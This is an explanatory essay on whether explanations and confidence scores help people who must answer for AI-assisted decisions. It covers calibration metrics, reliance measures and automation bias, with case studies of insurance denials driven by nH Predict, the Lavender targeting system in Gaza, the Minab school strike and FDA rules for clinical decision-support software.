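# Explanations and Confidence Scores for AI Recommendations That People Must Answer For

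## What an accountable person needs from a machine's recommendation

Decision-support systems are computer programs that recommend an action to a person who keeps the authority to decide. Doctors use them when screening for breast cancer, judges when setting bail, and military staff when sorting through sensor data. The *accountable person* is the human who makes or approves the decision and must answer for it afterwards.

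Designers try to help this person by attaching an explanation or a confidence score to the recommendation. Sometimes they build the whole system from rules simple enough to read, such as a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a sequence of questions. But Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), drawing on earlier experiments, report that people often fail to tell right advice from wrong, and that explanations have rarely brought the expected improvement.

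Suppose a surveillance system at a military camp detects three vehicles moving towards the perimeter at night. It recommends that the duty officer raise the alarm, which will send armed soldiers to the gate, and it displays "87% confident" beside the recommendation. She has perhaps forty seconds to decide, and she will have to write the report whatever happens. People in the camp may die if the vehicles are hostile and she waits, but if she raises the alarm and they are a late supply convoy, soldiers may fire on their own drivers.

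The scene is invented, but *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a similar design. The system highlights the paths of objects that enter a camp's first security perimeter, shows live footage, and indicates which features weighed most in the threat assessment (the number, speed and direction of the objects). The person alone makes the decision and can check whether the system's explanation is plausible. The system can also recommend gathering more information first, but *Meaningful human command* (2023), which deals with autonomous weapons, points out that a commander who waits to learn more may suffer greater losses.

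### Four questions about the officer at the screen

To act responsibly on a recommendation, the person accountable for the decision must be able to judge it against the evidence and her own knowledge, notice when it is wrong, give reasons for her decision afterwards, and refuse the recommendation in practice.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) examines when a human supervisor actually reduces the risks of a system, as the oversight required by the EU's AI Act for high-risk AI is meant to do. It concludes that the supervisor needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to refuse and have the refusal count. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, or a workplace that by default ignores whatever the supervisor does. Epistemic access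 means knowing enough about the situation and about what one can do in it, which involves both noticing and judging. Self-control includes keeping one's attention on the screen, which can be difficult during a dull shift.

Their conditions leave out giving reasons afterwards, because they set out to reduce risk and leave accountability for others to discuss. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of matching patients to clinical trials, is more specific about what a good reason contains. It defines an accountable decision-maker as someone who gives the decision, a rationale that traces how the decision follows from the inputs, the hidden assumptions behind it, and the conditions that would reverse it. The reversing conditions are the hardest to give. An officer who can say "if the lead vehicle had carried a convoy beacon, I would have held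 the alarm" has shown that she was deciding, which she could not show by only repeating what was on the screen.

A person can pass on one of the four questions and fail on another. Suppose the three vehicles are the late supply convoy. The screen reads "three objects, high speed, heading for the perimeter." Each item is true and may even be exactly what drove the recommendation. The officer can copy the line into her report, where it will read well. But a convoy in a hurry produces the same three items as an attack, so the line doesn't help her see the error.

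People may also recognise that a recommendation is wrong but struggle to justify rejecting it, or accept it anyway. A sergeant who hears the same lorries every week may know from their engines that the alarm is false, but struggle to explain in writing how he knew. An officer who clearly sees the error may still sound the alarm if her superiors investigate every alarm she rejects and none that she accepts.

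Usually, a machine makes a suggestion and a human approves or vetoes it. In the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), the record of a workshop on AI for the US Army, the engineer Karen Feigh describes this arrangement as often difficult for the human and sometimes impossible. She argues that deciding is the last phase of a cycle that also includes perceiving and assessing, and that a person who joins only for that phase tends to do it badly.

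### Why the model has no reasons to read out

The system has no reasons to list for the officer, at least not in the form she would want. Engineers train a model of this sort on a large number of past examples with known answers. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the known answers more often. The trained model then turns a new camera image into a recommendation through a long chain of arithmetic on a very large set of weights. The program never compares "three vehicles" with "moving fast" and records which mattered more. Any pattern that went along with attacks in the training examples can raise the output, even if nobody has a name for the pattern or it has no real connection to attacks.

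Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a *black box* if its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or if its owner keeps the function secret. An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow its computation. For the camp, it might be a short decision tree that raises the alarm if there are more than two vehicles, they are off the supply road, and they are moving faster than 50 kilometres an hour. The path through the tree is the reason for the model's output, so nobody has to reconstruct the reason afterwards.

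Such a tree can still be wrong, but the officer can see what it leaves out, such as whether a convoy is due. By contrast, Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing. A judge who does not know this cannot tell how far to adjust the score.

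When the model is a black box, the usual remedy is a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the output that a separate procedure produces after the model has been built. It describes how the model reached its output, not how the world works. The officer wants to know why the vehicles are coming, and can easily mistake the explanation for an answer to that question.

An explanation may also misdescribe the model. It is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the model computed. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case when it has legal consequences. In Rudin's example from the courts, a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history alone. Both correlate with race in the data, so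 a second model built to imitate the first could reproduce most of its predictions with a rule about race. That rule would be a false explanation of the original model, which doesn't use race.

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation of a black box can never be perfectly faithful, because a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model and make the model unnecessary. That is right, but it leaves room for explanations that are good enough. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts that view and adds that any check on an explanation must be able to refute it. Some explanation methods fail such a check because they produce the same output after researchers replace the model's weights with random ones, so their output does not show what the model learned.

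A faithful explanation can also leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

*Trust in AI* (2022) argues that people can trust a black box without seeing inside it, if they can run it at will on many inputs and build up a record of what it does. It holds that this kind of interaction is both necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither. The paper grants that interpretability can work with less data and helps when nobody has specified exactly what the system is supposed to do. The argument is quite persuasive for the army that buys the system and has months to try it. It is much less persuasive for the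 officer, because a good record over thousands of images doesn't show whether tonight's alarm is one of the failures.

### What the 87% means

A *confidence score* is a number or label that estimates how likely a recommendation is to be right. A typical neural network produces the score and the recommendation in the same calculation. It computes one raw value for each possible answer, then a formula turns these values into positive numbers that add up to one, and the largest becomes the score. This procedure does not ensure that 87 out of 100 recommendations with a score of 0.87 are right.

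A score for which this does hold is *calibrated*. The condition, for every level of confidence p, is

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

so that of 100 predictions made at 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The example is from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who found that a large image classifier of the time was far more confident than it was accurate. That finding has aged. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families of networks are both highly accurate and well calibrated. A buyer who wants to know about a particular product has to count.

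The standard way of counting is the *expected calibration error*. One sorts the recommendations into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that turned out right, and averages the gaps, with each group weighted by its size. Say a system has made 100 recommendations. It marked 50 of them 90%, and 40 of those were right. It marked the other 50 at 60%, and 30 were right. Then

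expected calibration error = (50/100) × |0.80 − 0.90| + (50/100) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.05

All of the 0.05 error comes from the recommendations marked 90%, which a hurried person is most likely to accept without checking, so the error may be more serious than it looks. For high-risk uses, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues also give the *maximum* calibration error, the gap in the worst group, which here is 0.10.

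The system was right 70 times out of 100. If only the display changed, so that it printed "70%" beside every recommendation, the expected calibration error would drop to zero. But the score would be worthless to the officer, because it would be the same for an alarm she should doubt and one she should believe. *Useful Confidence Measures* (Yona, Feder and Laish, 2022) points out that the scores of any system that always states its average accuracy are perfectly calibrated but useless in practice. Such scores lack *discrimination*, the degree to which confidence separates right recommendations from wrong ones.

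Yona and colleagues track a closely related quantity, sharpness, which is how much the actual accuracy varies from one confidence level to another. They show how it trades off against calibration. Count a right recommendation as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and take the average squared distance between the score and the outcome. It splits into

variance of the outcomes − sharpness + calibration error (with the gaps squared)

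For the system that said 90% and 60%, this gives 0.21 − 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.205. For the system that always said 70%, it gives 0.21 − 0 + 0 = 0.21. Lower is better, so the first system does slightly better even though it is miscalibrated. If a vendor advertises only a low calibration error, a buyer should also ask how well the confidence scores separate correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

Even a score that does well on both counts describes groups of cases. Suppose half of the alarms marked 87% occur on clear nights, when the system is right 99 times in 100, and half in fog, when it is right 75 times in 100. The average is 87%, so the score is calibrated, but it is off by 12 percentage points for every alarm. *Beyond calibration* (2022) shows that this can happen even to a classifier with the best possible accuracy. At the National Academies' workshop, the computer scientist Aaron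 Roth raised the same problem with a method that is guaranteed to include the true answer 95% of the time. The guarantee is an average over everybody, so the method might never include the true answer for a demographic group that makes up less than 5% of the population. One proposal would therefore tie the score to the conditions in which engineers tested the system, so that an officer looking into fog would at least learn whether they had tested it in fog.

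### Good reliance, and why agreement does not measure it

*Reliance* is what a person does with a recommendation. The simplest way to sort it is by whether the recommendation was right and whether the person followed it.

| | Person follows it | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

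Many experiments report a cruder measure, the share of cases in which the person agreed with the machine. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found such an agreement rate in eight of them. This rate doesn't show whether people accepted the right recommendations and rejected the wrong ones. Suppose the system that was right 70 times out of 100 was answering a yes-or-no question, so that rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right decision. Two officers each accept 70 of its 100 recommendations, so both have an agreement rate of 70%. One accepts 60 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones, and makes 80 correct decisions. The other accepts 70 at random, which on average means 49 right ones and 21 wrong ones, and makes 58 correct decisions.

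Filling in the whole table is better, but it still credits the machine with decisions that the person would have reached alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people decide first, then see the advice, then make a final decision. They count only the cases where the first decision and the advice differ, and measure how often people who started out wrong switch to right advice and how often people who started out right reject wrong advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the same rule because nobody can infer reliance from a case in which person and machine agreed from the start. This is easy to arrange in a laboratory, but an officer with forty seconds has no time to enter a provisional decision, so the logs from her shift will record what she accepted but not what she would have done alone.

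A person can also accept a recommendation without sharing the reasons given for it. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children, together with replies from three AI advisors built around each participant's measured values. Asked which advisor they would rather consult, participants most often (40%) chose one that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. These dilemmas have no right answer, so the result does not carry over to alarms or scans. Still, a click on "accept" is weak evidence that the person shares the reasons on the screen, and she may later have to defend those reasons.

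Asking people how much they trust a system does not show whether they rely on it appropriately. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A client may follow a bank adviser he does not trust because the advice still looks like the best option. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers nonetheless measure well-placed trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, often by counting agreement. In one experiment, Feigh's team gave people a better view of the information behind an AI's suggestions, without changing the AI or the suggestions. People became better at telling when the AI was mistaken but trusted its abilities less, so a survey of trust alone would have made the change look like a failure.

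The table also has a weakness, which is that it depends on hindsight. If the officer accepts a recommendation that had a 95% chance of being right, has nothing better to go on, and it turns out wrong, the table counts her as overreliant even though she made the sensible choice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, trace a contradiction in the literature to this definition of overreliance. Teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow the AI too little. Yet when researchers use the table to classify the errors, most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong advice.

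One way to assess a person's reliance on an AI is to compare how often they side with it when the two disagree with how often an ideal decision-maker would, given the same information. Part of the person's shortfall in performance comes from siding with the AI too often or too seldom overall. The rest, called discrimination loss, comes from siding with it in the wrong cases. Somebody who follows the AI too seldom may only need to hear how accurate it is, whereas somebody who follows it in the wrong cases needs help with the case at hand or a stronger motive to look closely.

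We know less about how these findings apply to a doctor or an officer than we might expect from the number of experiments. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, often doing tasks outside their expertise, and seven of the studies simulated the AI.

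## People who sign off on a machine's output: insurance denials and military target lists

Outside the laboratory, people who approve recommendations usually work for an organisation that has its own interest in the answer. NaviHealth, for example, manages nursing home care for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public health insurance for older people. Its tool *nH Predict* estimates how long a patient will need to stay. A case manager enters the diagnosis, other illnesses and details such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. The tool finds similar people among 6 million past patients and produces a six-page report with the estimate and a target discharge date.

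### From an estimate of 16.6 days to the end of payment

In 2019 the tool estimated 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the medical news outlet STAT, traced how NaviHealth used the estimate in her records. The company referred to it repeatedly when assessing whether she still qualified for coverage. Two days before the denial, a NaviHealth medical director cited it again while asserting that she had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. Medical notes from the time show that her pain was at the top of the scale and that she could not dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help.

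Walter spent her life savings on care while she fought the denial. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and concluded that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

Anyone who read the notes could have seen the problem without knowing how the model worked. Under Medicare's rules, the medical director had to decide whether the patient still needed skilled care, which can include care that only keeps her condition from getting worse. nH Predict instead estimates how long similar patients stayed. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that the length of a stay also depends on family support and on whether the patient can afford to pay. Some people in the database may have left because their money ran out, so even a perfectly accurate estimate of 16.6 days would not have been a reason to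 stop paying on day 17.

### A target of one per cent

UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought NaviHealth in 2020, the year after Walter's denial. NaviHealth's case managers assemble the records and recommend either more care or a denial. Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that case managers had to keep stays within 3% of the days the tool projected in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. The target applied to each case manager's patients as a group, so under the 2023 target, ten patients with a projected total of 100 days could stay for 101.

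Suppose one of the ten patients needs ten more days than the tool estimated. To meet the target, the other nine must leave a combined nine days early. Even if the estimates were right on average and every patient left exactly when ready, the total would still exceed 101 days in a large share of such groups, because recovery times vary by much more than a day. A case manager could reliably meet the target only by discharging some patients before they were ready.

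Former case managers told Ross and Herman that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch said NaviHealth fired her for filing documents late and missing her performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. Another case manager, who had 27 patients, and 40 in one recent week, said it was impossible to process everything correctly. A training document covered how to answer a nurse who argued that a patient was unsafe to leave. The answer was that the projection came from a comparison with similar patients, so "Why would this patient be any different?"

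The companies say physicians make the decisions. UnitedHealth told Ross and Herman that medical directors make adverse coverage decisions based on Medicare's criteria, not on the tool or a performance goal. NaviHealth described nH Predict as a guide for families and care providers. It said the 1% target was one of several measures and that it did not apply the target to individual patients' care.

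Case managers could not issue denials. In 2021, NaviHealth staff complained that the company was cutting off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. They also complained about one physician reviewer who kept overturning recommendations for more care, and a supervisor answered that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." A physician who hasn't read the notes has the authority to refuse but has nothing to judge the estimate against. NaviHealth said it trains its reviewers to read every document and was unaware of the complaints.

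Most of the former employees in this reporting are anonymous and one had lost her job, so their accounts of the pressure deserve some caution. The targets, however, come from the company's own documents. Several former employees found the tool helpful for understanding what a patient needed, and blamed the way managers applied it.

Patients can appeal to an outside contractor, but winning may not help for long. One former case manager said her supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that NaviHealth could restart its review. Another denial nearly always followed, so a successful appeal gained the patient three or four days. NaviHealth said repeated denials can have legitimate causes, such as when an obstacle to the patient going home has been removed.

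### What the court is deciding

In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth and NaviHealth in Minnesota. The judge held that federal law ruled out several of their claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead. Those claims depend on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. Whether the company kept that promise therefore matters more than whether the estimates were accurate.

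In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth must also produce documents on how the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations are evaluated, paid and disciplined. It does not have to disclose the data, rules or source code. UnitedHealth objected that one request rested on the "faulty premise" that the tool makes coverage decisions, and the court left that dispute for later.

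The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. NaviHealth brought its own reviewers and rules along with the tool, so the figure doesn't isolate the tool's effect.

The case is still in its early stages. In May 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the plaintiffs can sue as a class. In August the parties were arguing over damages based on overpaid premiums (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum has maintained that the suit has no merit, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The *Complaint* (2023) in a parallel suit against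 Humana, which also used NaviHealth, alleges the same 1% target.

### Twenty seconds for each name in Gaza

A medical director can at least take time to read a file. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reports how Israeli intelligence officers approved people as targets for air strikes in Gaza, based on accounts from six officers with first-hand involvement. They said a system called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Engineers had trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it looked for the same characteristics in everyone else. A high enough rating made a person a potential target. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people.

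About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They found that it had been right about affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt the lists without asking why the machine had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. For suspected junior militants, the only identity check left was to confirm that the target was a man, which an officer could do by listening to his voice. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. "I had zero added value as a human," he said, apart from being a stamp of approval.

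This check could not catch the mistake B. described as the most common, in which a militant gives his phone to his son, brother or another man and the system keeps treating the phone's user as the militant. The new user also has a male voice, so he passes the check.

Even if the 90% accuracy rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 of them were there wrongly, and the rate may not have held. B. said that superiors kept shouting for more targets, and that on days when targets ran out, officers attacked at a lower threshold. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to mark police and civil defence workers. The accuracy of a sample drawn at one threshold doesn't carry over to people added only by lowering the threshold, and one would expect more mistakes among them.

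B. nonetheless defended the method. He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and everyone there had lost people. His point is serious because the realistic alternative was a grieving and exhausted analyst. Testing it would require knowing the error rate of human analysts doing the same work in the same weeks.

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects much of this account. In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it denies using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Part of the disagreement may arise because officers under pressure didn't do what the directives require. But the two sides also disagree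 about whether the system rated people at all, and Abraham's sources are anonymous.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that if the reports of hurried review are accurate, the likely causes were automation bias (the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking), fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers of targets. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The military had said that the Gospel, a related system that marks buildings, helped it identify combatants quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

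### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US war with Iran, two American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian protection staff, overreliance on AI and too little time to finalise targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

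The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the analyst recorded this in a tool with no link to the official target database, and the note never reached the commanders. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Still, reviewers who did not compare new images with old ones had little reason to doubt the target, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

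The military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. Investigators found that some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Bloomberg reporting recounted in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it. Those staff may therefore have taken the absence of a warning as reassurance, although nobody had assigned that check to the software.

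It remains unclear how much AI contributed to the choice of target. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* describes human error as the key factor and the language model built into Maven as unlikely to be the main cause. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that no reporting so far shows an AI system choosing the school as a target by itself.

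### What a better explanation or score could have changed

nH Predict's 16.6 days looks far more precise than any forecast of an old woman's recovery can be. Suppose the report had said that half of all similar patients stayed between 11 and 30 days. That range would have answered the training document's question, because it shows that patients differ a great deal. But a case manager with a 1% target would have had little use for it.

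An explanation might have helped Walter's side more. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients in Wisconsin, told Ross and Herman that she often finds the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth says it routinely shares the findings, though not the report itself. The patient and her doctor have a strong incentive to look for errors in an estimate, so explaining it to them may be more useful than explaining it to an employee who is penalized for disagreeing.

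A faithful explanation from Lavender could have misled an officer just as the convoy's speed and direction misled the officer at the camp. "Communicates like a known operative" also describes a militant's relatives and some civil defence workers. A warning that the phone had recently changed hands would have been much more useful, if the officer had time to follow it up and permission to remove the name.

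Lavender already produced scores, and officers under pressure to find targets lowered the score required for an attack. Listing the test conditions alongside the score could have shown them that the 90% accuracy figure no longer applied, but it would not have stopped anyone who already knew that and wanted more targets.

At Minab, a confidence score calculated from the old record might well have been high, and an explanation would have pointed to the mistaken database entry that listed the place as military. The reviewers needed to see the analyst's note and the age of the evidence, since the imagery was seven years old, according to New York Times reporting that The Decoder cites. After the attack, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Better information had the best chance of changing the outcome in this case of the three, although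 staff in a hurry might have overlooked a date too.

### Whether being held accountable makes people check

One remedy for too little checking is to remind people that they will have to answer for the decision. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students performed a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave a wrong instruction. The researchers counted *errors of omission*, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not alert them, and *errors of commission*, in which they follow the machine against more reliable evidence. The staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence risked errors of omission. The medical director who cited 16.6 days despite what the notes showed came closer to an error of commission.

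Students made fewer such errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), an earlier experiment by the same group with professional pilots, found no significant effect of accountability imposed from outside. Pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked more and made fewer errors, but this is a correlation and may only mean that careful pilots also feel responsible.

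In a newer study, *Check the Box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues asked people to preselect job applicants using an AI system's recommendations. They gave some participants only general information, told others that the system could make errors, and reminded others that they were responsible for the decision. Participants who were told about possible errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly. To the researchers' surprise, the reminder of responsibility did not have this effect. The reminder was a weak form of accountability, since nobody in the experiment faced an investigation, but many organisations use the same form when they add a box to tick.

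The effect of accountability also depends on whom people answer to, and for what. Lerner and Tetlock concluded in their research review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), that accountability makes people think harder mainly when they know before forming an opinion that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. When people know what their audience wants, they tend to move towards it. NaviHealth's case managers said they answered to supervisors who wanted patients out by the projected date. More accountability to those supervisors would probably have made them follow the estimate more closely.

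### Whether a human signature adds control or only moves the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people often blame the nearest human operator for a failure of an automated system over which that person had little control. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Her cases include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447. B.'s description of himself as a stamp of approval fits this account. If a court asked who had decided that a man was a militant, the answer under the procedure would be the officer who listened to the man's voice for 20 seconds.

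Green makes a related argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies. He argues that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms as these policies expect, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto frontline staff. He wants agencies to show evidence that their form of human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. NaviHealth would have had difficulty meeting that requirement, since it could point Ross and Herman to no peer-reviewed study of how accurately nH Predict forecasts discharge dates, let alone of how well its reviewers catch the errors.

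Defenders of command responsibility reply that military law also holds officers above the lowest rank responsible. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) discusses this duty in relation to AI support. A commander can also be criminally responsible for crimes by subordinates that he knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the US military's Project Maven, holds that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The US military has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it remains unclear whether anyone started it before the Minab strike.

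This reply is weakest on what the commander can know. The IDF says commanders assess a strike on the information available to them beforehand, without hindsight. That standard is fair to a commander who has looked hard for information, but too generous to one who set up a process that brings him very little, unless the duty to verify also covers the process.

If it does, the defenders have a good answer to Elish and Green, because many of the important decisions took longer than 20 seconds. Somebody decided that 90% accuracy in a sample was good enough and that checking for a male voice was sufficient. At NaviHealth, somebody reduced the target from 3% to 1%. These people had time to ask for evidence and the power to refuse. *Meaningful human command*, the paper on autonomous weapons, makes a similar proposal, that commanders set out in writing beforehand what a system may do and under what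 conditions. Such a document would at least record who had accepted which error rate.

Responsibility at that level depends on whether outsiders can find out who made such decisions. The Minnesota court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict, and to name the board's members. The Pentagon had still not published its report on Minab by 23 October 2026, when retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision.

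## Legal tests of whether a recommendation is explained well enough

According to people who worked there, NaviHealth's reviewers and the officers using Lavender could refuse a recommendation but often lacked the time or information to judge it. US law on medical software addresses this problem. Software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates and may have to clear before it is sold. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some of this software, but only if it enables clinicians to check the basis of its recommendations for themselves.

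### How medical software avoids counting as a device

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document of 29 January 2026, sets out how the agency reads the law. Software escapes device status if it meets all four of these criteria:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment that measures the body.
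- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis in a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- Its maker intends it to enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Software that fails a criterion can still be sold, but as a device. Makers can therefore either explain the product well enough for a clinician to check it or accept that the FDA may check it instead. The guidance is not binding, so makers may enable the clinician's review in another way.

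For the review, the FDA recommends that makers state what the software is for, who should use it and on which patients. They should list the inputs, how staff should obtain them and the data quality required. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, including the general method (such as an expert panel or machine learning), the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. A doctor can then see whether the data included patients like hers, and which groups the software performed unevenly for or was not tested on. With each recommendation, the software should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or corrupted data. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and whether or not it is proprietary.

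A black-box model could meet these recommendations, because the "basis" is mostly the medical evidence for a recommendation and only partly the model's computation. This suits doctors, who mainly want to know whether a drug will help their patient.

Two of the FDA's examples differ mainly in what the doctor can look up. Both programs search a database of clinical studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographic details, then return a ranked list of authorised treatments. The cancer drug program passes. It explains how its makers selected the studies and how it ranked the drugs, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and provides the full reports with a summary of each study's strength. It also shows the warnings from the drug labels. The depression program fails because the doctor cannot get the full reports or see which studies best match her patient.

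Suppose the cancer program ranks a drug first because of a trial with 60 patients, none over 70. An oncologist whose patient is 82 can see that the trial may not apply, choose the second drug and write down why. A psychiatrist using the depression program couldn't make that check, because the program shows only the ranking.

The legal test concerns what the software's maker intends, so the software's status is the same whether or not the oncologist opens the report. In its examples of software that passes, the FDA assumes that the clinician has enough time and training to assess the evidence. A hospital that gives an oncologist three minutes per patient could defeat the purpose of the rule without changing the product.

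### Urgent decisions, images and repeated measurements

The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the independent-review criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. Software that searches patient records for signs of stroke or sepsis and raises an alarm is therefore a device. The agency also considers how much of the task the software automates. It cites automation bias as a reason for considering both urgency and automation, and notes that the bias grows when a decision is urgent.

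Whether the FDA oversees software that predicts heart trouble can depend on how far ahead the software predicts. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, if it meets the other criteria. If the software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, the agency treats it as a device that needs oversight.

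I think this is the most sensible part of the rule. By the same reasoning, a better explanation could not make up for the duty officer at the camp having only forty seconds, so the evidence that the alarm works would have to come from tests before her shift.

Under the criterion on images and signals, software that analyses a CT scan is a device however well it explains its result. A program that works from the radiologist's written report on the same scan can avoid being classed as a device, because the report counts as medical information. The agency has for many years regulated software that reads images and signals as a device, and the 2016 law did not change that.

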